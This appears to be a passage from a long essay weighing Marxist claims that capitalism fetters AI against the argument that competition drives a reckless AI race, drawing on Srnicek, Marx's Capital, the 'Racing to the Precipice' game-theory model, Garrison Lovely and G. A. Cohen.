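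This seriously weakens the claim that automation was already making workers redundant. It weakens the wage limit less, because we would expect labour to be cheap and machines to go unsold in a slow economy with many underemployed people. But it makes the lack of automation look more like a symptom of the slow economy than a cause. If firms aren't investing because they can't sell what they already make, then removing patents or encouraging research into robots won't do much to raise demand for labour.

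Benanav also doubts that a better society has to wait for full automation. He thinks people could use existing technology to share out the remaining work and guarantee everyone the necessities. This is close to the use-fettering view but gives machines a smaller part. He wrote before ChatGPT, so his productivity evidence can't settle what more capable AI will do, but his question about growth applies equally to such AI.

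Srnicek and Williams's position still has a following. Spencer's *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026) treats "post-work" thinking as one of two perspectives on AI and work that have become popular, along with the more hopeful strand of mainstream economics.

### Technology with a purpose in its design

The plan to repurpose capitalist technology assumes that it can serve other ends. Many on the left doubt this. A firm that wants to watch its staff, or to replace skilled workers with cheaper ones, will design its machines to do so, and the machines will still have that design after the firm is gone.

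Computerised share trading, which the reviewer in *A Marxist heresy* discusses, is a good test of whether technology can be separated from capitalism. It is plainly advanced, but its programs exist to profit from price movements that last fractions of a second, and it isn't obvious what a society without a stock exchange would do with them. The critic Benjamin Noys observes that left accelerationists stop short of endorsing it. The reviewer objects that Srnicek and Williams imagine capital as a parasite that one could simply remove, leaving a healthy technology behind. They also say little about who would decide what to keep. The reviewer does accept that any socialist future would have to take over a good deal of existing technology, and does not claim that technology is capitalist "through and through".

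The writer Cory Doctorow applies a similar idea to AI. He told Red Pepper that automation tends to be used for quality when workers lead it and for quantity when capital does. A transcription tool helps someone who chooses to use it, but an employer may install a system and hire people only to do what it can't, so that they end up helping the machine. The software could be much the same in both cases, so the difference may lie mainly in the terms of employment. Kayser-Bril goes further and doubts that generative AI makes work less tedious in the way earlier machines could.

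The objection applies more to some machines than to others. A program that times warehouse workers' toilet breaks has little use outside workplaces that monitor staff this way. Computer chips, by contrast, can run almost any program. Large language models seem to fall in between. Their general training gives them abilities that a hospital or a tenants' union could use, and companies then train them further to suit paying customers. A new owner could redo the later training for much less than it would cost to build the model from scratch.

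Project Cybersyn, the precedent Srnicek and Williams favour in the manifesto, supports this middle position. In the early 1970s, the Chilean government used the project's computers and economic modelling to help run nationalised industry. The ordinary telex machines and mainframe computer it relied on were taken over with little trouble, but its designers had to create the system that ran on them. Srnicek and Williams admit that the project failed and blame the political and technological limits of the time.

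The objection also affects how to measure use fettering. If a machine could serve better ends right away under new management, society is wasting productive power it already has. But if engineers would first have to redesign the machine, some of that power doesn't exist yet, and the critic has to show that the redesign would happen under another system.

### Srnicek on AI now

Srnicek's attention has moved from whether machines will replace work to who owns them. In a 2018 interview, *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left*, Srnicek and Butler already paired the promise of automation with a warning that the left had barely begun to challenge corporate power over technology. In the opening chapter of *Silicon Empires*, Srnicek (2026) calls his analysis "deflationary". He tries to avoid both hype and doom, sets aside artificial general intelligence and existential risk, and says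 that automation is not his main concern.

He divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, the data centres that house them, the models, and the applications built on top. The lower layers are more concentrated. He puts Nvidia's share of the market for specialised chips at 92 per cent, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the world market for cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet) at 64 per cent. The market for models looked much more competitive, with 96 organisations releasing 182 new ones in 2023.

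However, those organisations mostly have to rent their computers from the big three. Srnicek argues in *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, a podcast interview with The Blockchain Socialist, that because of this dependence AI is strengthening the large technology companies instead of disrupting them. Cerkez (2026), in *AI interregnum*, a review of the book, describes another technique, which Srnicek calls "control without ownership". A large company hires away a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, gaining its knowledge while avoiding the regulators who would examine a takeover.

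This is good evidence of monopoly power, but weaker evidence that monopoly is restraining AI. Nvidia's high prices have prompted its largest customers to design their own chips, and Srnicek describes them working together on alternatives to its software. He also reports that Microsoft has had to ration computing power among its own staff, which suggests a shortage more than a company keeping capacity off the market. Some of the firms he studies can also take an unfair share of the proceeds and still profit from spreading AI widely. According to the review in Public Seminar (2026), Amazon's strategy is to collect rent on its cloud from as many users as possible.

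Srnicek comes closest to the fettering thesis when he compares the United States with China. Cerkez explains that Srnicek follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain more in the long run from spreading a general technology through their industries than from inventing it first. Srnicek thinks China's policy of wide adoption might win over the American focus on the most advanced models. If he is right, the United States is use-fettering AI compared with China, because it has the better technology but gets less out of it.

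However, China is an odd alternative for a critic of capitalism. It also has private technology companies and wage labour, and Public Seminar reports that Srnicek sees a similar alliance between state and capital in both countries. The Chinese state does have more control over companies. In 2020 it blocked a $34 billion share sale by the finance company Ant Group as part of a campaign against what it called the "disorderly expansion of capital". But Srnicek attributes China's focus on adoption largely to its shortage of advanced chips. The comparison supports a case for a different industrial policy, but provides little evidence of what would happen under different relations of production.

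His expectations for work have also become more sober. In the Extrapolate podcast interview *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, he foresees more surveillance, insecurity and intense exploitation unless politics changes, rather than the end of jobs. As Marx would have recognised, an employer who can use software to get more out of insecure, badly paid staff has less reason to buy the machine that would replace them.

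## How competition could produce a reckless race

Marx explained why employers leave some machines unused, but he also explained why they rush to adopt any method that does save them money, and why their rivals then have to follow. A Marxist account of the AI race has to start with this second explanation.

### Marx's innovator and his rivals

In chapter 12 of *Capital Volume One*, Marx imagines a trade in which a worker makes twelve articles in a twelve-hour day. Each sells for 12 pence, or one shilling. Materials and wear on tools account for 6 pence of that, and the worker's labour adds the other 6. Over the day he adds 72 pence of value and earns 60 pence in wages, so the capitalist keeps 12 pence as surplus value.

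One capitalist then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Each still needs 6 pence of materials, but the day's 72 pence of new value is now spread over twice as many articles, adding 3 pence to each. Each of his articles therefore contains 9 pence of value, while his competitors' still contain 12. He has twice as many to sell, so he cuts his price to 10 pence to attract more buyers, which is still a penny above the value of each article. On 24 articles, he makes an extra 24 pence a day, and his surplus value triples from one shilling to three.

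*Extra surplus value* is the additional profit that a firm earns by using a new method to produce more cheaply than its rivals. It disappears once they all use the method. The table shows the daily figures in pence, assuming wages stay the same. The first two rows are Marx's, and the other two follow from his numbers.

| | Articles | Price | Sales | Materials and wages | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
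| Everyone, at first | 12 | 12 | 144 | 132 | 12 |
| The innovator | 24 | 10 | 240 | 204 | 36 |
| A rival who keeps the old method | 12 | 10 | 120 | 132 | −12 |
| Everyone, once the method has spread | 24 | 9 | 216 | 204 | 12 |

The third row shows why Marx writes of a "coercive law of competition". The rival has changed nothing about his workshop, but his profit of a shilling a day has become a loss of the same amount, so he must copy the new method or go out of business.

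In the last row, everyone is twice as productive as before but earns the same profit. Customers have gained from the lower price, but the innovator has to find another improvement to regain his extra profit. Marx adds that capitalists as a class gain only if the cheaper goods are ones workers live on, because employers can then pay lower wages.

Left-wing writers have applied this to AI. *The Gamble*, an essay by Krist WM for the group Plan C, retells Marx's example with a bakery owner who buys a dough-mixing machine and profits until the other bakeries buy one too. Krist WM thinks the same pressure explains why AI executives sign warnings about extinction and then spend even more on building AI. An executive may believe the warning and also believe that stopping alone would ruin the company.

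### From fast to reckless

Neither a dough mixer nor anything in Marx's example is very dangerous. His mechanism explains why firms innovate quickly, but an industry could innovate quickly and safely. A reckless race requires at least one more condition, that precautions take time or money.

Suppose the innovator's new method sometimes starts fires, and a safeguard would prevent them but slow his workshop to 20 articles a day. While only he has the method and sells at 10 pence, he can afford the safeguard. His profit is 20 pence a day, less than the 36 he would make without it but more than the 12 he made before. Then his rivals copy the method without the safeguard, and the price falls to 9 pence. At that price they make 12 pence a day, but he makes nothing and can no longer afford the safeguard, even though it prevents as many fires as before.

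Some precautions also make a product better. An AI model that doesn't follow its instructions may be dangerous, but it is also irritating to use, so a company has a commercial reason to fix it. Competition is more likely to make companies skip precautions that customers don't notice, such as spending weeks testing whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

Recklessness is also much more likely when most of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. According to Jacobin's 2024 cover story, Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, said in a debate about extinction, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." That is sensible enough for a product that mainly hurts its makers or buyers, since a bakery that poisons its customers, for example, will soon lose them. But a criminal who uses an AI model for fraud may be satisfied with it, and his victims may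 never have heard of the company that built it.

Suppose a company could release a model a month earlier by skipping some tests, but skipping them carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does £50 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is £500 million. If the company is worth £10 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, so their expected cost is only £100 million. They will skip the tests if the extra month is worth £200 million to them.

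Competition makes a month's delay more expensive. If the company had no rivals, its customers would still be there a month later, and the delay might cost it only £50 million. In that case it would run the tests. With rivals, some of those customers would sign up elsewhere. A monopoly can also be reckless with other people's safety, but competition gives a company more reason to be.

Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article includes both conditions. He describes companies "cutting corners on safety to win more market share" while "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear".

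This reasoning applies less well to human extinction than to fraud, because the owners of an AI company would die along with everyone else, and limited liability would not protect them. Anyone who thinks companies are racing towards extinction needs to explain why people would take a risk they fully share.

### A race in which everyone shares the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses game theory to explain how competition could produce a reckless race. Their model is not Marxist and includes no wages, owners or classes.

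In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4, and loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5.

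The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.2 means a 20 per cent chance of success and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A rival's success is therefore as good as its own to a team with no enmity, and as bad as a disaster to a team with an enmity of 1.

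The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could do better by changing only its own. If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins, and

leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at full enmity, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At half enmity, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

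The case of half enmity shows where the formula comes from. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team, which is 0.2 behind, can overtake by choosing a level just below 0.4. That gives it almost a 40 per cent chance of success, worth nearly 0.4 to it. If it stays behind, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success, but the leader's success is worth only half as much to the second team as its own. Staying behind is therefore worth 0.3, so the second team overtakes. If the leader drops to 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.2, so it no longer has any reason to overtake.

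Both teams would be better off if they agreed that the leader should take every precaution. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the second team 0.5 instead of 0.2. But once the leader was taking those precautions, the second team could do better still by breaking the agreement, so people can end up making a disaster likely even when they know they would share in it.

### More teams and more information

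In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effects of adding more teams, or of teams knowing less about each other, depend on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum, and a team gains one point by dropping every precaution. A higher maximum makes it harder for a weak team to win by being careless.

With a maximum of 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

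| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row. When the teams know nothing about capability, carelessness harms a team only if it would have won anyway. That happens half the time with two teams but only one time in five with five, so each team in the larger field has less to lose by cutting its precautions. When everyone's capability is public, a larger field also tends to leave the leader with a smaller lead.

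More information about where competitors stand usually makes the race more dangerous too. A leader that can see a rival close behind will drop most of its precautions, while a leader that doesn't know its position has less reason to. The paper calls this result surprising, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes greater openness will make the race less reckless.

Both results have exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, more teams can reduce the risk. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of one half, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent with two teams but 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Publishing everyone's capability can also be safer than keeping it private when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, enmity of one half and a maximum capability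 of 0.5, publishing cuts the chance of disaster from 78 to 67 per cent.

The model is useful for showing which changes would raise or lower the danger, but these percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that a team which takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that only the winner can cause one. In reality, a company in third place could easily release something harmful. Armstrong and colleagues call the model simplified and suggest refinements, such as different levels of enmity between different teams.

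Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger in the model, so "Racing to the Precipice" suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Merging is an uncomfortable suggestion for the left, since Srnicek and others complain that AI is already controlled by too few companies. The model doesn't cover what a single winner would do with its power.

Ordinary business can produce enmity without hatred. If a company will go bankrupt unless it wins, its managers have good reason to mind losing, however much they like the people at the other company. A shareholder who owned equal parts of both would have much less reason to care who won. Marx's account can complement the game theorists' model by explaining why a firm might be unable to accept second place, while the model shows how that affects safety.

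Good intentions can have the same effect. A developer that is sure its rivals would use powerful AI to dominate everyone else has high enmity, and may race harder because it cares about the result. Rival governments could fear each other in the same way, whatever their economic systems.

### Racing to survive and racing for a prize

The two races differ in what happens to the losers. In Marx's race, which has no finish, the innovator gains a small, temporary advantage, and his rivals can stay in business by copying him. In the game theorists' model, the first team to finish wins the only prize.

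A race for survival is likely to produce steady corner-cutting. The firms expect to be in business next year, so they have some reason to protect their reputations, and governments can learn from early accidents and write rules. Factories were dangerous for decades under this kind of competition, but people had time to make them safer. In a race for a decisive prize, a good reputation does little for a company that comes second, and people may not get the chance to learn from an accident.

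In a race for a prize, a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. In Marx's race, a lead is temporary because rivals copy whatever produced it, so a company that promises to be more careful once it is ahead may never stay ahead long enough to keep the promise.

Krist WM moves from a race to survive to a race with one winner without quite saying so. The bakery owner innovates to survive, but the "ultimate winner" in AI may gain the power to reshape production, while those who nearly win risk ruin. The dough mixer example doesn't show that competition creates such stakes, since the other bakeries can all buy a mixer. But the essay does suggest how the first race could lead to the second, because the bakery owner could sell bread below cost until his rivals fail and then buy their bakeries.

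In Jacobin, Lovely sets out the argument that AI could produce a decisive winner if AI systems became as good as human scientists and could work on improving AI. A company with such systems could use them to extend its lead, and rivals could no longer close the gap by copying. Lovely also expects AI to have a "winner-takes-all dynamic" like the one in software.

So far, AI developers have copied one another a lot. Srnicek counted 96 organisations releasing new models in 2023, which suggests that no one had already won. Krist WM mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced a model at a fraction of the cost of American ones and alarmed investors, who feared that they had paid too much for its competitors. This is very close to what Marx's innovator fears. But if company leaders believe that only one company can win, they may take the risks that go with such a contest, even if their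 rivals would in fact have caught up within a few months.

The cost of building AI adds to the pressure. In *The AI arms race*, published in the journal International Socialism, Alexander writes that the industry spends far more on buildings and equipment than on labour. Data centres in the United States used about 60 terawatt-hours of electricity a year between 2010 and 2017, and 176 in 2023. Supercomputers with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on 200,000. Alexander thinks competition between firms has fused with competition between states.

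Delay costs a company more when its equipment is expensive. If a company spends £10 billion on chips that will be worthless in five years, the chips lose about £38 million in value every week. The company can still use them to run its existing models during a safety delay, but the delay postpones the new product that was supposed to pay for them. But few companies can afford to spend so much, which limits the number of teams in the race. In most versions of the game theorists' model, having fewer teams makes the race safer.

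### Lovely's case against the companies

Lovely begins his Jacobin article with people who would not much mind if machines replaced humanity. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent this "speciesist". But most of the argument is about people who do mind and keep developing AI anyway. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described to Lovely "a dangerous race between companies". A researcher at Google told him that big companies were in such a hurry to win market share that they saw safety as "a kind of silly distraction". Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, who doubts that intentions matter much under such strong competitive pressure.

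The game theorists' model suggests that Hendrycks slightly overstates his case. Intentions matter in the model, because a team that doesn't mind losing will take full precautions. But he is right that caring about safety is not enough, since a team can care a great deal about it and still be unwilling to lose.

For a Marxist, the best part of the article is its explanation of how people who weren't seeking profit come to need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all began as independent organisations with a mission. Training large models cost more than they could raise as charities or small firms, and by the end of 2023 DeepMind belonged to Google, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. A developer at one of the leading labs told Lovely that the lab's leaders sought profit mainly to raise funds, but that investors then pressed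 them to seek more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2021 that the incentive for unlimited profit made the company's founders "very nervous".

This is accumulation in roughly Marx's sense. The founders may want money only to build AI, but they can't build it without investors, and investors want a return. A lab that refused to seek profit couldn't buy the chips it needed to stay near the front.

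Lovely adds that the race may select for recklessness as well as encourage it. Plenty of people believe that AI might destroy humanity, he writes, but those who founded AI companies were the boldest and the most willing to take risks. If a hundred equally talented people estimate the danger of building powerful AI, and only the five people with the lowest estimates go ahead, the companies will be run by people who have probably underestimated the danger. This would happen even if none of them felt any pressure from the others.

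Competition could also make the companies that use AI less careful. Lovely expects market pressure to push them to give AI systems more power and autonomy as the systems improve. A bank that has a person check every decision its software makes will be slower and more expensive than one that has a person check one in a hundred. If the software is nearly always right, the second bank will win customers for years before anything goes wrong, and the first may have to copy it, much as in Marx's example.

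Much of the article's evidence comes from interviews, often with people who already campaigned on AI safety or who spoke anonymously. They are good witnesses to how the race felt from inside, but they can't tell us how careful the same companies would have been without it. Lovely compares about 400 full-time AI safety researchers in 2022 with nearly 30,000 researchers at a single AI conference the year before. This suggests that safety was a small field, but it doesn't show that competition kept it small, since a new field with few experts might have been small anyway.

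Besides profit, he mentions the glory of creating superintelligence as a motive. Glory may be an even stronger reason to race than money, because few people remember who came second, whereas a company can make good money from the second-best product.

### The perfect worker

Lovely also explains why the prize is so large. The leading labs want to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would be at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. A compliant AGI, he writes in Jacobin, would be "the worker capitalists can only dream of", since it would be tireless and need no bathroom breaks. He quotes Marx's remark that a machine is a means of producing surplus value. An ordinary machine replaces one kind of labour, as a dough mixer replaces kneading, whereas AGI would in effect produce labour itself, which an employer could use for almost any work done at a computer.

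In Marx's example, the capitalist who doubled his output gained 24 pence a day. He would have saved 55 pence a day if he had kept the old method but replaced his worker, whom he paid 60 pence, with a machine that cost 5 pence to run. A company that sold such machines could collect a share of that saving from every trade at once.

It would also make low wages less of an obstacle to automation. Lovely imagines a future model that could do most of a worker's tasks for a few dollars a day. At that price, even badly paid office workers would cost more than the model, though hotels would still need people for physical work such as changing sheets.

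Replacing workers could benefit an individual firm but hurt capitalists as a whole. In Marx's theory, surplus value comes from labour, while materials and equipment only pass on the value they already have. If every firm replaced all its workers, competition would push prices down and no surplus value would be left, except perhaps for whoever owned the AI and could charge the others to use it. Even if Marx's theory of value is wrong, it is unclear who would buy the products once workers had lost their wages.

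Lovely treats this as a political question. In an interview about the Jacobin article, he said that AGI would probably mean far fewer jobs but more production, and that people would then have to decide what to do with the surplus. Srnicek and Williams wrote something similar about automation. Lovely differs from them mainly over whether we would reach that point safely.

Lovely's later work puts more weight on labour. *The Bosses' Oldest Dream*, another article for Jacobin, argues that people designed the first computers with labour discipline in mind and that the AI industry is completing that work, to the detriment of young white-collar workers. In his 2026 book, *Obsolete: The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us — and How to Stop It*, he argues that a "tiny group of people", backed by the world's richest organisations, is trying to make the rest of us obsolete. According to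 Jacobin's review, he treats the subject as a problem of political economy, whereas other recent authors have started with workers' own experience. The reviewer admits that his argument may sound paranoid, but reports Lovely's reply that the companies have been remarkably open about wanting to do away with human labour.

The "tiny group" fits a little awkwardly with the claim that competition drives the race, since competition would put the same pressure on whoever replaced them. The two claims can both be true, because competition may set the direction while only a handful of companies have the money to take part. The race would then be easier to address, since an agreement would need to bind fewer companies. Lovely, in *Obsolete*, is arguing partly with readers who think nobody can stop the race.

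An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, objects that the public debate has become a choice between machines and humans, and gives Lovely's book as an example of one side. It argues that the meaning of AI will depend on the uses people design for it, and that we are "still driving the story". Lovely could agree that people are in control, but he complains that very few of them are, and that each is afraid to slow down before the others do.

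## Whether both accounts can be true at once

The claim that capitalism holds AI back may or may not contradict the claim that it drives AI forward too fast, depending on what "holds back" means.

If fettering means that a technology stops improving, the two accounts can't both be true, because the race account is about companies whose models keep becoming more powerful.

If fettering means slower growth than under another system, both accounts can be true, because they compare capitalism with different alternatives. Suppose AI capability now doubles every eight months. It might double only every twelve months if the same companies had no rivals, and every six months in a socialist economy that pooled all its chips and researchers. Competition would then be speeding up AI development, even though capitalism as a whole slowed it compared with socialism.

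This is awkward for anyone who holds both views. A person who thinks 64-fold growth is dangerously fast has little reason to want 256-fold growth, and might well welcome the fettering that prevents it.

Both accounts can be true if the danger comes from skipped precautions rather than from speed. A public project that shared its research might run every test and still finish sooner than competing companies. But some precautions take time. Lawmakers need months to write a rule, and a hospital has to learn how a model fails before relying on it. Faster development gives them less time, however careful the engineers are.

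The two accounts may also be about different machines. Srnicek and Williams complained that most American firms never installed industrial robots, while Lovely is worried about frontier models. Capitalism could be too slow to automate badly paid warehouse work and too quick to build superintelligence. The accounts would then be compatible, but neither would have much bearing on the other.

The two accounts are much easier to reconcile if fettering means bad use, since a technology can improve quickly and still serve poor ends. Tom Walker's book proposal, *Der Gefesselte Marx*, finds this reading in the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks Marx wrote shortly before his 1859 preface, which say that "the development of all wealth rests on the creation of disposable time". Walker concludes that capitalism holds back people's freedom to develop rather than the quantity of goods. In the same notebooks,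 Marx lists limits that capital places on production, such as making only what will sell, and adds that capital tends to expand regardless of them. Walker says the result is more machines and workers than industry can employ. Marx could therefore describe restraint and headlong expansion as parts of one process.

Someone can want AI put to better use without wanting it built faster. But they may want more people to use it, and that has risks too, because a model with an undiscovered fault can do more harm in a thousand hospitals than in ten.

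### Cohen on output and leisure

G. A. Cohen went further in chapter 11 of *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, arguing that competition makes capitalism both develop technology quickly and use the results badly. He was writing in the 1970s about rich societies, chiefly the United States.

Cohen's argument starts with a single firm, which must keep increasing the money value it controls or go bankrupt. He says this is true whether the firm aims at profit or at growth, so the argument could also cover an AI company that accepts losses while it wins customers. Like Marx, he thinks competition forces firms to raise productivity. He adds that this continues even when a few large firms dominate an industry, because they still compete with other industries for customers' money and with other employers for skilled staff.

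People can use higher productivity either to make more or to reduce toil. Cohen uses "toil" to mean activity to the extent that it is unappealing and people do it for pay or some other reward. Shorter hours and better working conditions both reduce it. He argues that capitalism tends to favour more output, because a firm that chose less toil would give up sales and profit and become less able to compete.

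Marx's example of a capitalist whose new method lets a worker make 24 articles in a twelve-hour day instead of 12 can illustrate this. Suppose he sends his worker home after six hours, with 12 articles made and a full day's wage of 60 pence. If the price stays at 12 pence an article, he makes the same profit as before, 12 pence a day. But if his rivals then adopt the method, work full days and bring the price down to 9 pence an article, he takes in 108 pence a day, spends 132 on materials and wages, and loses 24.

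The safeguard against fires became unsustainable in the same way. Providing leisure or safety reduces output, so a firm that provides more of either than its rivals do may go out of business. Cohen accepts that a firm could survive without expanding its output if other firms also held back. But each firm can gain by expanding while the others hold back.

In one example, citing the historian T. S. Ashton, he says that when mines began to use safety lamps in 1813, the first result was more coal rather than more safety, because miners could now work seams that had been thought too dangerous. AI companies could respond to safety research similarly. If a new technique halves a model's mistakes, a company might make the same product safer, or it might give the model work that was previously too risky.

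Cohen accepts that more output can be the right choice. People who are short of food and clothing may gain more from extra goods than from extra leisure, and he credits capitalism with producing those goods. Capitalism's bias towards output becomes harmful when people already consume a great deal but still spend much of their lives on work they would rather not do. Capitalism then, he writes, "brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door". He believed that the United States had reached this point, but admitted that this was a judgement and not a proof.

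### How far the argument reaches

One objection is that workers could ask for shorter hours instead of more pay. Cohen replies that companies constantly advertise goods but have no reason to advertise free time. Chris Bertram, writing for Crooked Timber, finds this reply weak. He thinks Cohen should have given more attention to governments, which stigmatise people who seem to be avoiding work and help people borrow in order to consume.

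Bertram also cites figures that count against a strong version of the argument. According to the economists Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park, working hours have fallen since 1870 by roughly half in continental Europe and about a third in English-speaking countries. Germans worked 231 more hours a year than Americans in 1960 but 365 fewer in 1998. Researchers dispute this history, and some find that American hours rose after 1970. Still, market economies have divided the gains from technology very differently, so competition alone doesn't determine how they are divided, and unions and laws can offset much of the bias.

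For AI, this makes the first half of Cohen's argument easier to defend than the second. We have good reason to expect competing companies to improve their technology quickly. Whether people then use it well depends much more on other conditions in the society.

Cohen also thought that the bias came mainly from producing for a market, not from the division between owners and workers. He concluded that an economy of employee-owned firms, whose workers shared the income fairly equally, would still tend towards too much output. If he was right, worker-owned AI labs that competed for customers might race as well.

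Cohen thought a planned economy would at least be free to choose leisure, though he conceded that the Soviet Union had not. He once suggested to some Soviet academics that a factory manager could report his own pollution and ask for money to deal with it. A sociologist told him not to be naive, because the authorities would replace such a manager with someone more discreet. Late in life Cohen accepted that complex economies need markets, but as far as Bertram knows, he never went back to ask what this meant for the output bias. Anyone who uses his argument against the AI companies therefore has to explain how their alternative would restrain competition, as well as who would own the labs.

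### Speed and acceleration

Williams and Srnicek suggest another way to reconcile the two accounts. Their manifesto, published by Critical Legal Thinking, discusses the philosopher Nick Land, who believed that capitalism's speed alone could bring about a technological "singularity", after which humans could eventually be discarded. They reply that his outlook "confuses speed with acceleration". They are criticizing Land's form of neoliberalism, not capitalism in general, but they add that "we" may be moving fast only within limits that capitalism sets and never changes. Acceleration in their sense is also "navigational", meaning it includes exploring and finding new directions.

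The distinction has a parallel in physics. A car that takes a bend at a steady 30 miles an hour is accelerating, because its direction is changing, while a car that holds 100 miles an hour on a straight road is not. On this view, the AI companies could be racing along one straight road without accelerating, and a left accelerationist could complain about that without wanting them to go any faster. But Williams and Srnicek don't keep to this distinction consistently. They also say they want to accelerate "the process of technological evolution", which sounds a lot like wanting more speed.

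Williams and Srnicek's claim that capitalism can produce speed but not acceleration is hard to test as they state it. Suppose an AI company builds a system that discovers new medicines. A defender of capitalism would call this a new direction. Williams and Srnicek could answer that the company still sells the medicines for profit, so the limits haven't moved. If anything a company does for profit counts as mere speed, their claim is true only by definition.

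Joshua Cohen made a similar complaint about using the standard of living to test for fettering. A critic could still make the claim about acceleration testable by choosing a measure in advance, such as the number of different technical approaches that receive serious funding. If nearly all the money went into larger versions of one kind of model while test scores kept rising, that would look like speed without much change of direction. Williams and Srnicek suggest another measure when they complain that technological gains have not led to "less work or less stress". If AI spread widely and people worked shorter hours for the same pay, that would count against their claim.

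Even then, the critic would need a comparison, because a public laboratory might also put most of its money into one approach, and would be right to do so if that approach worked best. The claim mostly redefines progress unless the critic has both a measure and a comparison. With both, it can be useful, but it becomes a version of the complaint about bad use.

### Whether the race itself is a fetter

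Another way to connect the two accounts is to argue that the race itself holds AI back. Labs in a hurry may spend too little on learning how to make AI safe, and may withhold their findings from rivals. Useful knowledge would then grow more slowly than without the race. None of the works discussed so far makes this argument, so it has to be judged on its own merits.

It fits Marx's terms well, because the forces of production include knowing how to check whether a model will do what people ask of it. A hospital can't sensibly hand over its prescriptions to a system that nobody knows how to check, however capable it is.

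Competing labs might also produce too little of this knowledge. Suppose a new method of testing models would cost £30 million to develop and would save each of five labs £10 million in accidents. Together they would save £50 million, so the method is worth developing. But a lab that paid for it alone would lose £20 million, whether it published the method or kept it secret. If it published, each rival would save £10 million without paying anything.

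Labs could have this problem without a race, because any firm may hope that another will pay for research everyone can use. A race makes it worse, because money and staff spent on testing are not available for the next model, and a lab afraid of losing has more reason not to help its rivals. A jointly funded institute could develop the method and give it to all five labs.

This version also avoids the awkward conclusion that more powerful models should come sooner. A critic could say that capitalism fetters AI even if a better system would develop its capabilities more slowly, because that system might develop safety knowledge faster.

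However, the race could also speed up safety research, because researchers may be able to study some dangers only in the very capable models it produces. If the alternative to the race is a single military project, that project might share even less than competing companies do.

It is also harder to show that the race reduces productive power overall than to show that it holds back knowledge about safety. Suppose racing labs make their models 50 per cent more capable each year, while cooperating labs manage 30 per cent. If both start at 100, they reach about 759 and 371 after five years. Suppose also that people can trust the racing labs' models with only 40 per cent of what they could do, but the cooperating labs' models with 90 per cent. Society then gets 304 units of use from the race and 334 from cooperation, so the race is a net fetter. A year later, the race is ahead by 456 to 434.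 The result could change again if a serious accident led people to stop using the models. The claim about safety knowledge is therefore plausible, but the claim about overall productive power depends on how much poor safety limits what people can do with AI, and for how long.

### What each version predicts

Spending on safety should help test the race account, which implies that a lab will devote a larger share of its resources to safety when it has a clear lead than when rivals are close behind. The share matters more than the total because a fast-growing lab can spend more on safety every year while giving it less priority.

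The predictions below follow from the arguments, and assume that other things stay equal.

| Version | Pace of capability | Breadth and purpose of use | Openness of research | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fettering as a halt | Little or no improvement | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Fettering as relative slowness | Slower than under a named alternative | Slow spread where labour is cheap | Patents and secrecy delay progress | No clear prediction |
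| Fettering as bad use | Fast or slow, but fast on G. A. Cohen's argument | Mainly what pays, with more output favoured over shorter hours | Less sharing than would benefit society | Low where buyers don't notice the benefit |
| The race | Faster than without rivals | Early release, with less testing | Less sharing as rivals get closer | A smaller share as rivals get closer |
| The race as a fetter | Fast, while safety knowledge lags | Limited where mistakes are costly | Little sharing, even of safety findings | Less than if the labs cooperated |

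## Whether frontier AI is being held back

Figures from 2025 and 2026 are enough to determine whether capitalism has stopped AI from developing, but they only partly show whether it has slowed AI down or put it to poor use.

### Capability and money

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many tests into one Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.

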